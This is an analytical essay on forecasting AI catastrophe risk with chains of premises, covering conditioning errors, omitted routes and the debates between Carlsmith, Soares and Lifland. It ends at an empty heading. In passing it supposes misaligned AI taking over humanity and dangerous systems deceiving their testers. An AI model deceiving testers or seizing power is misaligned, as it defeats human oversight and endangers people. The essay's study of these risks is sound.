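A forecaster who gives a premise 60% may not be very confident in that number. One could allow for this by replacing the number with a range of possible values. Froolow (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, did this for a version of Carlsmith's chain and concluded that the risk was probably much lower than most people working on AI safety thought.

Froolow asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probabilities of six premises, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). The outcome in question was an out-of-control AGI permanently disempowering humanity, so the questions left out deliberate misuse. The average answers were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%.

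Froolow then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why people have seen no sign of alien civilisations. A computer picked one survey answer at random for each premise, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, while around one in twenty was 50% or higher. The essay's headline figure was 1.6%, which is the geometric mean of the odds converted back to a probability. Grouping the six premises into four produced fewer extremely low products but barely changed this figure.

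Many products are low because one low probability lowers the product more than high probabilities for the other premises can raise it. Four premises at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth premise at 100% leaves the product unchanged. With several uncertain premises, there is a good chance that at least one will get a very low probability.

This makes the distribution of products lopsided, but it doesn't lower their average. Take two premises, each equally likely to deserve 20% or 80%. The average for each is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. If the two are independent, the four possible products are equally likely:

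- 20% × 20% = 4%
- 20% × 80% = 16%
- 80% × 20% = 16%
- 80% × 80% = 64%

The median is 16%, but the mean is (4 + 16 + 16 + 64) / 4 = 25%, the same as without the uncertainty, because the rare high product offsets the more common low ones. The mean stays the same for any number of independent premises, since the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means.

By that rule, the average of Froolow's 5,000 products should have been close to 18.7%, but a commenter called Ross gives it as 9.65% in the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*. Chance is very unlikely to cause so large a gap in 5,000 draws, and the lopsided distribution can't cause it, so something else about the calculation must have lowered the average.

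Ross mainly objected to using 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe. Suppose you can press a button that wins you $80 or loses you $20, and your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Your overall chance is 25%, so pressing the button gains you $5 on average. If you used the geometric mean of the odds instead, you would put your chance at only about 9% and refuse. Ross accepted that a geometric mean can be a good way to pool different people's forecasts. But a person who has settled on a range of probabilities and has to bet should use the ordinary average.

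Froolow replied that there was a reasonable case for either average and that the essay was about the whole distribution. If half the possible worlds have little risk and a few have an enormous amount, it would be valuable to find out which kind we live in. Froolow also acknowledged that anyone who learned that ours isn't a low-risk world should become much more worried.

"Low-risk world" has no obvious definition, though, and the share of such worlds depends on which facts a person treats as fixed in each world and which they leave to chance. Ross pointed out that a 10% risk can be an even chance of a 1% or a 19% risk, or a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk. Half the worlds are below 3% in the first case, and nine-tenths are in the second. In Froolow's simulation, the worlds differ according to which survey respondents the computer happened to pick. The distribution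 therefore measures how much 42 people disagreed, and it measures the risk itself only if their disagreement matches what is really uncertain about AI.

Froolow also warned that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Because the computer picks each answer separately, it can combine one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about containing a dangerous system, even if people who are pessimistic about one are usually pessimistic about the other. In the example with two premises, suppose it is equally likely that both probabilities should be 20% or that both should be 80%. The product is then either 4% or 64%, and its mean rises from 25% to 34%.

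## Failing to condition on earlier premises

In the last example, correlation between two premises raised the answer from 25% to 34%. With more premises, the gap can be much larger.

Suppose an argument has six premises, and we are equally likely to be in a world where each has a 90% chance of being true or a world where each has a 10% chance. The unknown fact that determines which world we are in, such as how hard AI is to control, is a *common cause* because it makes several premises true together or false together. A forecaster who considers each premise by itself should give it 50%, and multiplying the six estimates gives 1.6%. But the true probability that all six hold is 26.6%, the average of 53.1% (0.9⁶) in the first world and almost zero in the second.

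The chain rule still gives the right answer, because it calls for conditional probabilities and only the first premise deserves 50%. Once premise 1 has come true, the first world is nine times as likely as the second, so the probability of premise 2 is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

After two premises have come true, the first world is 81 times as likely as the second, and premise 3 has a probability of 89%. The remaining three premises each have a probability of almost exactly 90%. The product of all the premises' probabilities is 26.6%.

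The same mistake could halve an estimate like Carlsmith's. He gave 40% to safe systems being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, 65% to the dangerous ones doing over $1 trillion of damage, and 40% to people then permanently losing power. He meant these numbers to be conditional on the earlier premises, but suppose he had judged each premise by itself, and that all three depend on how competent AI developers are. Suppose also that the probabilities are 70%, 90% and 70% if developers are incompetent, and 10%, 40% and 10% if they are competent. If the two cases are equally likely, the averages match Carlsmith's numbers, but the chance that all three premises hold is 22%, not the 10% that comes from multiplying the averages. The full chain of premises then gives 11% instead of 5.1%.

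Conditioning on earlier premises can also lower the probability of a later one. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, governments will be on the alert, which could make a permanent loss of power less likely. A forecaster who forgets this will give too high an estimate. The usual complaint that failing to condition makes estimates too low depends on the premises mostly making each other more likely.

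### Supposing something and learning it

Yudkowsky's claim that people adjust too little when they merely imagine a surprise has some experimental support. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked 60 Princeton undergraduates how likely Bill Clinton was to have won or lost particular swing states in the 1992 presidential election. One group first watched an experimenter look up the result in another swing state. A second group only supposed that result, and a third heard nothing about another state.

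Students who had learned the first state's result gave an average probability of 64% that the second state went the same way. Those who had supposed the result gave 53%, and those who heard nothing about another state gave 51%, so supposing a result had almost no effect. The two states actually went the same way in 60% of the pairs. The average Brier score was 0.18 for learning and 0.25 for supposing, the same score a person would get by always answering 50%.

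Two other experiments used cards that each showed an animal and a coloured square. Students who saw one half of a card judged the other half more accurately than students who had to suppose what the first half showed, although the average answers were about the same. Each group in the three experiments had only 20 students, and each task had only one condition to suppose. But the election result is close to what critics of premise chains describe. If a forecaster fell short by the same proportion on five premises in a row, giving 53% where they would have given 64% after learning that the condition was true, the product would be only 39% as large as it should be.

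Zhao and colleagues suggest that people can't imagine what it would be like to believe the supposition. Someone who heard that lions were roaming the neighbourhood would change their mind about many things they would have trouble listing in advance.

### Revising a prediction but not the outlook behind it

AronT, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2023 that people make this mistake because their predictions about different premises often come from one general outlook. Someone who expects sudden jumps in technology tends to think both that alignment will be hard and that an AI system could take over quickly. Someone who thinks society gives in to strong incentives will expect companies both to build dangerous systems and to deploy them. When such people suppose that one of their predictions was wrong, they revise that prediction but not the outlook, and then use the same outlook to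 estimate the next probability.

For example, suppose a sceptic expects AI companies to catch problems before those problems cause harm. The sceptic is asked to assume that the companies missed three problems in a row, and then to estimate the chance that they will catch a fourth. A company that has only ever found problems after they caused harm will probably find the next one the same way, even though fixing the first three might seem to leave fewer to worry about.

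AronT also points out that people usually make these estimates because somebody disagrees with them. If the first three premises come true against a sceptic's expectations, this is evidence that the other side understands something the sceptic doesn't, even if the sceptic can't tell what. AronT compares this to a trader who bets against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer on three successive days and loses money each time. On the fourth day, the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, despite having learned nothing about Boeing.

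To look for a shared outlook, AronT took the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave its premises, converted them to log-odds and calculated the correlation between each pair of premises. Most of the correlations were positive, so reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too. AronT advised trusting this result "almost not at all". The correlations aren't independent of each other, so the usual significance test is invalid, and AronT had to leave out one reviewer and match another's differently worded premises to Carlsmith's.

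Even with better data, such correlations wouldn't show that any reviewer had failed to condition, because two people with opposite outlooks could each condition perfectly and still produce them. The correlations matter more to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. If that reader averages the reviewers' answers for each premise and multiplies the averages, the result will be too low, for the same reason that 1.6% was too low in the example with two worlds.

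AronT's last argument is mathematical and concerns *logical inductors*, idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them as they do more computing. Suppose a simple procedure keeps producing statements that contradict neither each other nor the reasoner's axioms. As the list grows, the probability the reasoner gives the next statement, assuming all the earlier ones are true, approaches 100%. The reasoner comes to trust the procedure without having to understand it, so this happens even if the statements have no logical connection and each looked unlikely by itself.

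The same effect occurs with ordinary probabilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that the person who wrote a list of premises is right about everything, and that otherwise each premise independently has a 50% chance of being true. The chance that six premises are all true is then 6.5%, about four times the 1.6% from multiplying 50% six times. If all six turn out to be true, the forecaster should give a seventh an 89% chance. However many premises the list contains, the probability that all of them are true never falls below 5%.

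The theorem is about very long lists, so it doesn't establish how much to trust the author of a list of six, and an argument about AI isn't the output of a simple procedure. The 5% floor is still a useful check. A forecaster whose premise-by-premise estimates multiply to 0.1% is implying at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that people who believe every premise are right, and might not accept that if asked directly.

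### Donald Trump's six stages

Nate Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of getting through each of six stages: an early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the contests in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame at the convention. Darrow (2016) reported in *Donald Trump’s Success Stumps Analytics Whiz Nate Silver* that Silver later compared Trump's run to a change in the rules that nobody had noticed. If bad press and hostile party leaders could no longer sink a candidate, that one change improved Trump's chances at every stage.

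Suppose Silver had put 10% on such a change in August 2015, and had given Trump a 90% chance at each stage if it had happened. For Trump's overall chance of passing the first stage to stay at 50%, his chance at each stage without the change would have to be about 46%. His probability of winning the nomination would then have been 6.1% instead of 1.6%. By March 2016, when he had passed four stages, his probability of passing the last two would have been 59%, much closer to the prediction markets' 74% than Silver's 25% was. So with better conditioning, Trump would still have looked unlikely to win in August, but the forecast would have adapted much faster.

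It is less clear that multiplication caused the mistake. New America's *Democracy's Revenge* notes that Silver's figure rose only to "about 5 percent" in September. In November, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he still put the odds considerably below 20%, and the following May he conceded that "we basically got the Republican race wrong". Silver may have been sceptical to begin with and just used the six stages to express it. Sam Wang, a rival forecaster, was harsher about the stages themselves in the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*. He thought that people could have recognised Trump as a serious contender starting at some point between July 2015 and January 2016, and that the theory of six stages had committed Silver's site to the wrong path.

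Trump's nomination can't refute a 2% forecast, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. It is ten times as likely under a 20% forecast as under a 2% forecast, so it is some evidence for the higher one. But Yudkowsky picked this example when Trump was already winning, which weakens that evidence. Among 50 independent, perfectly calibrated forecasts of 2%, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the events will happen, and a critic looking for an example will choose that one.

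### Transformative AI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) contains the best-known premise chain about when advanced AI will arrive. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor, which they took to be $25 an hour.

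| Requirement, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| People invent a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 for the equivalent of an hour's human work | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
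| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The first five requirements alone multiply to 1.1%, so the technical hurdles in the first half of the table lower the product more than the possible disasters in the second half.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid the multiple-stage fallacy. They agreed that AI progress, running costs and chip production were "massively correlated", and said that their 46% for chips and power would have been much lower if they hadn't assumed the earlier steps. They also adjusted downward in places, because they expected a world close to transformative AGI to face more danger of war and stricter regulation.

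Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that the two authors had adjusted enough for the earlier premises. One of the main worries about war was that China might invade Taiwan, a centre of chip production, but one critic argued that Taiwan may matter far less if chip production has expanded massively. One of the authors called this a "great criticism" and accepted that they might have assumed a distribution of factories too close to today's. The same critic argued that heavy regulation would slow research, so regulation is probably lighter in a world where the research has succeeded.

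Readers were also confused about what the last five probabilities assumed. One objection was that if the first five requirements have only a 1% chance of being met by 2043, they would probably be met just before the deadline, if at all, leaving little time for a war to interfere. The reply was that the war would come earlier, before the requirements were met. The first five probabilities assume a world without disasters, and the last five are the chances that no disaster disrupts progress in that world. A forecaster can condition carefully and still get a bad answer if the forecaster or readers lose track of which world a probability applies to.

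The most important common cause in this chain is the pace of AI progress. Sanders noted in the discussion that the paper gave a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100, a hundred times the figure for 2043. Much of the doubt was therefore about speed, and fast progress would help meet most of the requirements on time. Suppose there is a 10% chance of progress so fast that each of the first five requirements becomes 90% likely. This possibility alone contributes 5.9 percentage points to the chance of meeting all five, and 2.2 points after allowing for the disasters, which is more than five times the paper's total.

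The question hasn't resolved, and it can't resolve in favour of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders until 2043, though it would resolve against them as soon as transformative AGI arrived. Events up to late 2026 have changed what some of the factors should be, most clearly the first. The median Metaculus forecast of 2032 for transformative AI is hard to reconcile with a 40% chance that nobody will have the algorithms by 2043. The third and fifth factors should probably be higher too, because the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen steeply since 2023 and investment in chips and data centres has risen sharply.

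The evidence on the second factor is mixed. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes AI models struggling with messy real-world work in experiments where they ran a shop and a café. It treats the gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Progress in software is also only indirect evidence about robots. None of the disasters had derailed AI by late 2026. If the 30% risk from war was spread evenly over 20 years, getting through the first three and a half raises the chance of avoiding it from 70% to about 75%. Making the same adjustment for all five disasters raises the product of the chances of avoiding them from 38% to about 45%.

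Someone who updates this chain can easily repeat the original mistake of not conditioning on earlier premises. For example, raising the first three probabilities to 95%, 80% and 50% without changing the others increases the product from 0.4% to 4%. But AI that learns faster than people and costs less than $25 an hour could help design robots and chip factories. If the probabilities of those two requirements also rise to 90% each, the product is about 12%.

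Forecasters' opinions about when AI will arrive have also tended to shift together. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, short forecasts spread in early 2025 after OpenAI's first reasoning models, became less popular later that year, and returned in early 2026, while AI itself got steadily more useful throughout. A forecaster who fills in all ten rows in one sitting may let that month's mood influence every estimate.

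### Whether a wider record exists

Nobody seems to have compared a large set of forecasts made by multiplying stages with what happened. AronT thinks the method gives answers that are too low and had seen several people call this an empirical finding, but had found no good evidence for it. The two cases above aren't good evidence either, because critics picked both for looking too low.

Two anecdotes support multiplying stages, though neither includes a comparison with another method. A comment on Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* quotes a Facebook discussion in which a forecaster for the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters multiplied stages "all the time". Sanders had also done well in several tournaments, on questions such as how efficient a new type of solar cell would become, but credited common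 sense, time and luck, and advised against giving the results much weight.

Researchers could test for this error before final outcomes are known by collecting premise chains published in advance and scoring each premise whose predecessors had all come true. If the premises that forecasters had called 50% likely came true 80% of the time, the forecasters weren't conditioning enough on the earlier premises. By March 2016, four premises in Silver's chain had come true, each of which he had given 50%. That would happen about 6% of the time if his estimates were right. A general conclusion would require dozens of chains, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

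### The case for multiplying carefully

Jeff Kaufman tried to condition each probability properly in a cryonics estimate. A footnote explained that each one assumed nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong. For example, the collapse of society could also put the company storing the bodies out of business, so Kaufman counted only the chance that the company would fail in a society that hadn't collapsed. One of the last problems on the list was that simulating a revived person might be too expensive. Kaufman gave this a low probability because a civilisation that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers.

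Kaufman nevertheless agreed with Yudkowsky that it is "really hard" to absorb several imagined surprises, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post illustrated the difficulty with Kaufman's numbers, which implied only about a 3% chance that everything would go well through the end of storage. If it did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics becoming popular and well funded. More money would also make it more likely that somebody develops revival technology. The commenter thought nine out of ten of the remaining risks would shrink, and doubted that anyone could make all those adjustments across roughly 30 probabilities.

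Defenders of premise chains answer that forecasters should keep multiplying but condition better, since the chain rule is true by definition. Another commenter complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" confuses splitting up a question with making mistakes while doing so, which lets people dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. This is a real risk, because readers can't tell from low numbers alone whether a forecaster failed to condition or conditioned perfectly and holds different opinions about AI.

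The charge of failing to condition on earlier premises can also be a convenient reason to raise an estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares gave the three premises in a version of Carlsmith's argument 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. He suspected that this was too low, partly because he hadn't allowed enough for this error. But the error can't have lowered his total much, because the total would be only 85% even if the last two premises were certain once the first was true.

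### Ways to condition better

A forecaster can start by asking why the earlier premises came true. In the cryonics example, it helped to find an explanation (cryonics became popular) and ask what else it would change. For AI, if safe systems have turned out much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, the explanation might be that the dangerous ones deceive their testers, or that companies in a race have stopped testing properly. The forecaster can give each explanation a probability, estimate the probability of the next premise under each, and take the weighted average. This draws the forecaster's attention to their outlook, which AronT says people leave unchanged.

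When the same explanation, such as fast AI progress, keeps coming up across premises, it is easier to account for it at the start. The forecaster can multiply the premise probabilities once assuming fast progress and once assuming slow progress, then average the two products, weighted by how likely each pace is. The example with 90% and 10% worlds used this method, which didn't require calculating the 82% or the 89%.

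It also helps to write each premise's unconditional probability next to its conditional one. If the two are the same for every premise, the forecaster is treating the premises as independent and should be able to defend that. Another test is to reverse the order of the premises, because the chain rule gives the same product in any order. Suppose a forecaster gives premise A 50% and premise B 60% if A is true, for a product of 30%. If the forecaster gives B 40% by itself, A must have a probability of 75% if B is true. If 75% seems far too high, at least one of the other three estimates is wrong.

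The most common advice is to imagine living in the world where the earlier premises have come true. The forecaster might picture the year, what the newspapers are reporting, and which experts have had to admit they were wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that people who learned a fact used it better than people who supposed it, which is a reason to try this, but they didn't test whether vivid imagining closes the gap. A vivid picture could also make the next premise seem likelier than it is, since forecasters in Istanbul gave a higher probability to a diplomatic break when the question added an invasion of Poland. A forecaster can limit this risk by picturing only what the earlier premises imply and leaving out any detail that would itself need a probability.

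## Routes left out and the choice of what to split

A forecaster who conditions perfectly on every earlier premise has still calculated only part of the probability of catastrophe. The whole of it is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe and all premises true) + P(catastrophe and at least one premise false).

A premise chain gives the first term. The second covers the *omitted routes*, the ways a catastrophe could happen without all the listed premises being true. This term can be significant even if each omitted route looks unlikely, because when the chain's product is low, nearly all possible futures fall under the second term, and a small risk in each of them adds up.

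### What the second term can hold

The invented forecaster with five premises got a product of 2.9%. The next table groups the remaining 97.1% by which premise fails first, and lists an invented chance of an AI catastrophe for each group of futures.

| First premise to fail | Chance of this | Chance of catastrophe anyway | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work | 20% | 1% | 0.20% |
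| 2. Some systems' goals conflict with what people want | 32% | 5% | 1.60% |
| 3. Those systems get enough access to do global harm | 24% | 1% | 0.24% |
| 4. People fail to stop them | 14.4% | 2% | 0.29% |
| 5. The damage is permanent | 6.7% | 2% | 0.13% |

The added risk is about 2.5%, which brings the total to 5.3%, nearly twice the product. About two-thirds of the added risk comes from futures where AI does what its operators want. Those futures count as safe in the chain, but a dictator with obedient AI might take power permanently.

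If the chain's product is c and the average risk in other futures is r, the total risk is c + (1 − c)r. A 3% risk in those other futures doubles an estimate of 2.9% but raises an estimate of 77% by less than one percentage point. Omitted routes therefore matter mainly when the chain gives a low estimate.

Sienicki and Sienicki keep a second term of this kind in their formula. They point out that the two terms never overlap, even though the same cause, such as competition between companies, can increase both.

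They also warn against judging a safeguard only by the share of civilisation-scale catastrophes that would be recoverable. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and a fifth of catastrophes would be existential, so the existential risk is 2%. A safeguard that prevents mostly recoverable catastrophes might reduce the chance of a catastrophe to 4% and the existential risk to 1.8%. The share of catastrophes that would be existential rises from 20% to 45%, even though both risks have fallen.

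The size of the second term in a real chain depends on how necessary the premises are. Carlsmith, whose six premises ran from advanced AI becoming possible by 2070 to a permanent loss of human power, discussed this with Nate Soares in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith argued that basically any story of this kind of catastrophe includes his last three premises (enormous damage, the loss of power, and that loss being a catastrophe), and that the main stories also involve strong incentives and hard alignment problems. He suggested that the omitted routes might be futures where incentives are weaker, or where alignment is easy "but we mess up anyway", and he doubted that they accounted for more than half the risk from power-seeking AI. This claim is modest because it still allows omitted routes to account for half the risk, which would double his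 5% estimate.

### Cars that won't start

People are bad at judging how much a list leaves out. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. It used a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. The failure was a car that wouldn't start, and the full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) plus a seventh for "all other problems". They asked people to imagine 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and divide them among the branches.

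Some people saw a tree with three of the six main branches missing. They should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems", and the instructions reminded them that the listed categories probably didn't cover everything. The last column gives the share they would have needed to assign to "all other problems" to match the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Group | Main branches shown | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed |
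|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | all six | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | battery, fuel, engine | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | all six | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | battery, fuel, engine | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems harsh, because on the same shortened tree the students made 16% of the necessary adjustment and the mechanics made 41%. The groups of mechanics were tiny, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that more knowledgeable people were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

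In a second study, which is closer to the problem with p(doom), people who saw a shortened tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. So leaving routes off a list can lower the estimate for the whole event as well as the estimate for "other".

Nobody has measured how much people adjust for missing routes to AI catastrophe. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for them. If he under-adjusted as much as the mechanics did, an addition of two points should have been about five.

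*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) set out to test three possible explanations for the effect. People may not think of the missing causes (availability). They may put a missing cause under a listed heading, for instance by counting a faulty starter as a battery problem (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Which explanation is right matters for AI, because trusting a list is sensible if an expert wrote it, but forecasters who write their own premises can't justify overlooking missing causes that way.

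The needed shares come from the answers of people who saw the full tree, who could have been wrong about why cars break down. The two sets of answers are inconsistent, but the longer list didn't necessarily produce the better ones.

### Listing can also inflate

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposes that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Breaking a description into specific possibilities raises its judged probability, while breaking up the alternative lowers it. Someone might give 5% to "an AI catastrophe" and 9% to "a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, an AI-designed disease, a war between automated armies, or AI in some other way", even though both descriptions cover exactly the same futures.

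Tversky and Koehler also found that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but that their probabilities for three or more possibilities generally add up to more. A forecaster who gives 5% for catastrophe and 95% for no catastrophe therefore looks consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when someone asks about each route separately. The excess over 100% was smaller when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities.

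A longer list can improve an estimate by reminding people of a route they had forgotten. It can also lead them to give too much probability to routes they had already considered. The judged probability goes up in both cases, so a forecaster can't tell from the increase alone which has happened.

The number of categories also affects the estimate. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, propose that people start by giving every listed category an equal probability and then adjust too little. Suppose eight teams are left in a tournament. Someone asked whether Ghana will win may think of two possibilities and start from 50%, while someone asked which of the eight teams will win may start from 12.5%.

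In five studies, Fox and Clemen found that people tended to spread probability too evenly across the options they were given, for both separate events and continuous quantities. This bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it affected even top experts in decision analysis, the field that designs such questions. Fox and Clemen argue that the earlier explanations for the fault-tree results can't fully account for it.

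Equal shares can't fully explain the fault-tree results either. Each shortened tree had four categories, so an equal share was 25%. A person who starts at 25% and moves partway towards 46.8% should end up between the two, but the students gave "all other problems" only 14%. The second student group and the mechanics were also below 25%. These people probably also failed to think of many of the missing causes.

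This pull toward equal shares may help explain why AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a mean answer of 16.2% when asked directly but 9% when they divided 100% among five outcomes. An equal share is 50% with two possible answers and 20% with five, so the pull would make the direct answer higher, though the questions also differed in other ways.

### Does catastrophe or survival need more to go right?

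Soares's main objection to the structure of Carlsmith's argument was that it made catastrophe depend on a series of conditions, so that survival followed if any one of them failed. If people avoid extreme probabilities, whichever outcome requires every condition to hold will look unlikely. The next table gives an artificial case with six items at 50% each, where the steps are conditional on the earlier ones and the routes are independent.

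| What the forecaster lists | What has to happen | Implied probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps to catastrophe | all of them | 1.6% |
| Six independent routes to survival | at least one | 1.6% |
| Six steps to survival | all of them | 98.4% |
| Six independent routes to catastrophe | at least one | 98.4% |

Carlsmith had also worded his argument positively, as a list of ways for things to go well, because some people think it more virtuous to be sceptical of whatever claim is in front of them. That version gave a 95% probability of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replied that this did not test the argument's structure, because it only negated the same chain of premises.

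He proposed writing a chain for survival as well. For example, he supposed that humanity will survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and AI researchers take alignment seriously and work on it competently. Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. He stressed that these weren't his own numbers.

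His answers to Carlsmith's three-premise version had given a 77% chance of catastrophe. On the six-premise version he answered 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%, eight points lower. He had predicted that the second total would be lower, and he took the result as evidence that he was making the multiple-stage error himself. This is a rare case of someone answering both versions without trying to make the totals agree.

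Soares also suspected that Carlsmith's 5% mostly came from the structure of the argument. Six premises at 50% each give 1.6%, three give 12.5%, and 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two. This is weak evidence, because if the structure had determined Carlsmith's answers, his three-premise version should have given a probability about eight times as high as his six-premise version, and the two nearly agreed. But Carlsmith had aimed for that agreement, so it doesn't rule out Soares's suspicion either.

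Carlsmith didn't accept that either side's conclusion should be split into a chain of conditions by default. He thought some claims do require many things to happen, and that a good argument should have as many separate conditions as the claim does. His example was a prediction that somebody will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Splitting that prediction into parts is correct, and the resulting probability should be tiny. He thought the AI argument needed at least two stages, since the AI has to be built and then everyone has to die as a result, and that three was close to the minimum.

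His reply to the survival chain was that its conditions aren't all necessary. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy alignment problem. In other words, Soares's chain has omitted routes too, and they lead to survival. Suppose people certainly survive if all three conditions hold and have a 30% chance otherwise. The total chance of survival is then

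0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30 ≈ 0.46,

and the chance of catastrophe falls from 77.5% to 54%.

Soares agreed that some arguments need many conditions and others don't, but he still thought that survival was the outcome that needed them, and that listing ways to survive had made Carlsmith's estimate much too low. They disagree partly about whether people could recover from a serious AI accident and learn from it. Survival has many routes if they could, but a lot has to go right beforehand if the first serious accident kills everyone.

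Soares expected few warnings, because he thought that an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would almost always be able to kill everyone. He also thought that people would waste any warning they got. He called the coronavirus a 10-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and bet that it wouldn't end research worldwide that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but pointed to the public reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents. He could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. Soares granted that such a disaster might have that effect, but thought the scenario too specific to be likely.

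### Avoiding disaster and reaching safety

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, raised a related objection, comparing the problem to a strategy board game in which a good player thinks about which positions would make winning likely. For AI, a winning position is one where nobody will build a system that takes over, now or later. Carlsmith's premises describe a disaster for people to avoid. Lifland accepted that this difference in framing should technically not matter, but expected Carlsmith's framing to make readers' estimates too low.

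One reason is that Carlsmith's premises about deployment cover every company and government that might release a dangerous system, but a reader may picture only one. If each of 20 developers independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Someone who thinks about a single developer and answers 5%, or even 10%, will give far too low an estimate. Real developers copy each other's methods and respond to each other's accidents, so their risks aren't independent and the true figure would probably be lower than 64%.

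Carlsmith replied that aiming for a near-perfect future would make the question too broad, because it would include misuse of well-behaved AI, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that a state where nobody deploys such systems is important and that his report could have emphasised it more. Lifland agreed to leave out the unrelated dangers, but still wanted forecasters to ask which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

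Much of this dispute depends on the deadline. Suppose a forecaster thinks that by 2070 there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, a 40% chance of lasting safety, and a 50% chance that neither has happened yet. Counting every failure to reach safety as a catastrophe would wrongly raise the estimate of catastrophe by 2070 from 10% to 60%. Permanent survival requires one of Lifland's winning positions, but people could still be alive in 2070 without having reached one. The forecaster should still report the 50%, because people in those futures would remain in danger after 2070.

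### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also wanted forecasters to consider more routes to catastrophe, and this can lead to the opposite error. Suppose someone lists ten ways AI could destroy humanity and gives each a cautious-sounding 5%. Adding them gives 50%, and if the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is 40%. With 100 routes at 1% each, the sum is 100% and the independent calculation gives 63%. Few people would feel comfortable assigning 0.01% to a route they have just seen described in detail, so a long enough list can make almost any disaster look likely. Critics call this the reverse multiple-stage fallacy.

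Adding the probabilities of different routes to catastrophe overstates the total if the routes overlap. "A company releases AI too early because of competition" and "a misaligned system takes over" can describe the same catastrophe, which would then be counted twice. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that their own pathways (misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment) overlap in this way. Treating routes as independent also gives the wrong total if they share a cause. In the extreme case, where ten routes with a 5% chance each all happen together or not at all, the total is 5%.

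The inflation is harder to notice when nobody writes numbers down. Someone may raise a direct estimate simply because there are many ways for things to go wrong. This criticism doesn't apply to Soares's 77%, which didn't come from a list of routes. It does apply to one of his reasons for thinking 77% too low, which was that catastrophe could also happen in ways that don't quite satisfy the premises. But that reason couldn't have changed his estimate much, since it could have added at most 23 percentage points.

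### A reactor study and its record

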